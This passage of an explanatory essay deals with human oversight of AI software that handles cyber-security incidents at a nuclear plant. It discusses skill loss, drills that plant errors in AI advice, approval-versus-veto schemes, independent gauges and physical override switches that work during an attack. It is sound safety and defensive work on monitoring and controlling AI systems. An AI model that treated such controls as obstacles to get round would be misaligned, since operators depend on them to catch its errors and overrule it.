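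Staff may also lose skills if software handles most alarms. If a plant had 365 alarms a year and five crews, each crew would handle 73. If software dealt with all but ten, each crew would handle two, and those would probably be the hardest. CISA warns that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails. But Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) thought there was only weak evidence, for complex work, on how far automation harms people's handling of failures, so they ran their own experiment with licensed crews in a full nuclear simulator.

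A plant can test whether its staff catch mistakes in an AI system's advice. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) proposes doing this by planting mistakes in the advice. A nuclear plant should do so on a simulator. Staff would have to catch all of about 60 planted mistakes to show with 95 per cent confidence that they miss fewer than 5 per cent.

Such drills would fill a gap in SecODD. Its intervention probability covers whether a qualified person can override the software in time, but not whether that person notices that an override is needed. If staff can override the software in time in 95 per cent of cases but recognise only half of its mistakes, they will correct about 48 per cent of those mistakes.

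### What a person needs in order to decide

How much time a person needs to answer the software depends on what happens if nobody answers. Watkins and colleagues compared software that waits for approval with software that acts unless someone vetoes it. The veto arrangement produced faster responses on some tasks but more time pressure. At a plant, a veto would suit actions that do little harm before someone notices them. Software should not act on a pump controller without approval, because an operator who hasn't answered may be busy with the pump.

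The person also needs information that doesn't come from the software or the suspect equipment, such as a reading from a hardwired gauge or a report from a technician standing beside the pump. Otherwise, an instrument could mislead them, as one misled the operators at Three Mile Island.

Explanations from the software don't reliably prevent over-reliance on it. According to research summarised in *Trusting the Tool* (2026), they can increase over-reliance, though they reduce it when checking the answer is much easier than working it out alone. Asking people to decide before they see the recommendation also reduces over-reliance. Before reading what the software recommends disconnecting, the shift manager could spend a minute noting what the plant can do without.

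The override has to work during an attack. If staff can reconnect a device only through the network that the software has blocked, or with an account that it has locked, they cannot overrule the software. A physical switch inside the protected network would avoid both problems, if staff on every shift have practised using it.

The control room and the cyber team also need each other's information. An analyst may see that a controller's traffic is hostile without knowing that the controller is holding the water level steady. The shift manager may know what the controller does but not that its traffic is hostile. CISA advises security teams to work out with operators which functions can continue under isolation, and for how long. It recommends reviewing response plans at least quarterly and testing them at least once a year. The plan should also name who decides when the two teams disagree.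 In the imaginary plant, the shift manager decides on anything that could affect the reactor or its cooling.

Another Halden study gives a reason for caution about putting a cyber adviser in the control room to bring the teams together. Crews in the study had a technical adviser who was supposed to give independent advice. According to Bye, the adviser took on tasks from the shift supervisor and became just another member of the crew. The adviser had a better overview when watching the crew on video from a separate room. A cyber adviser may likewise be more useful in a nearby room, with a separate set of readings and a direct phone line to the shift manager.
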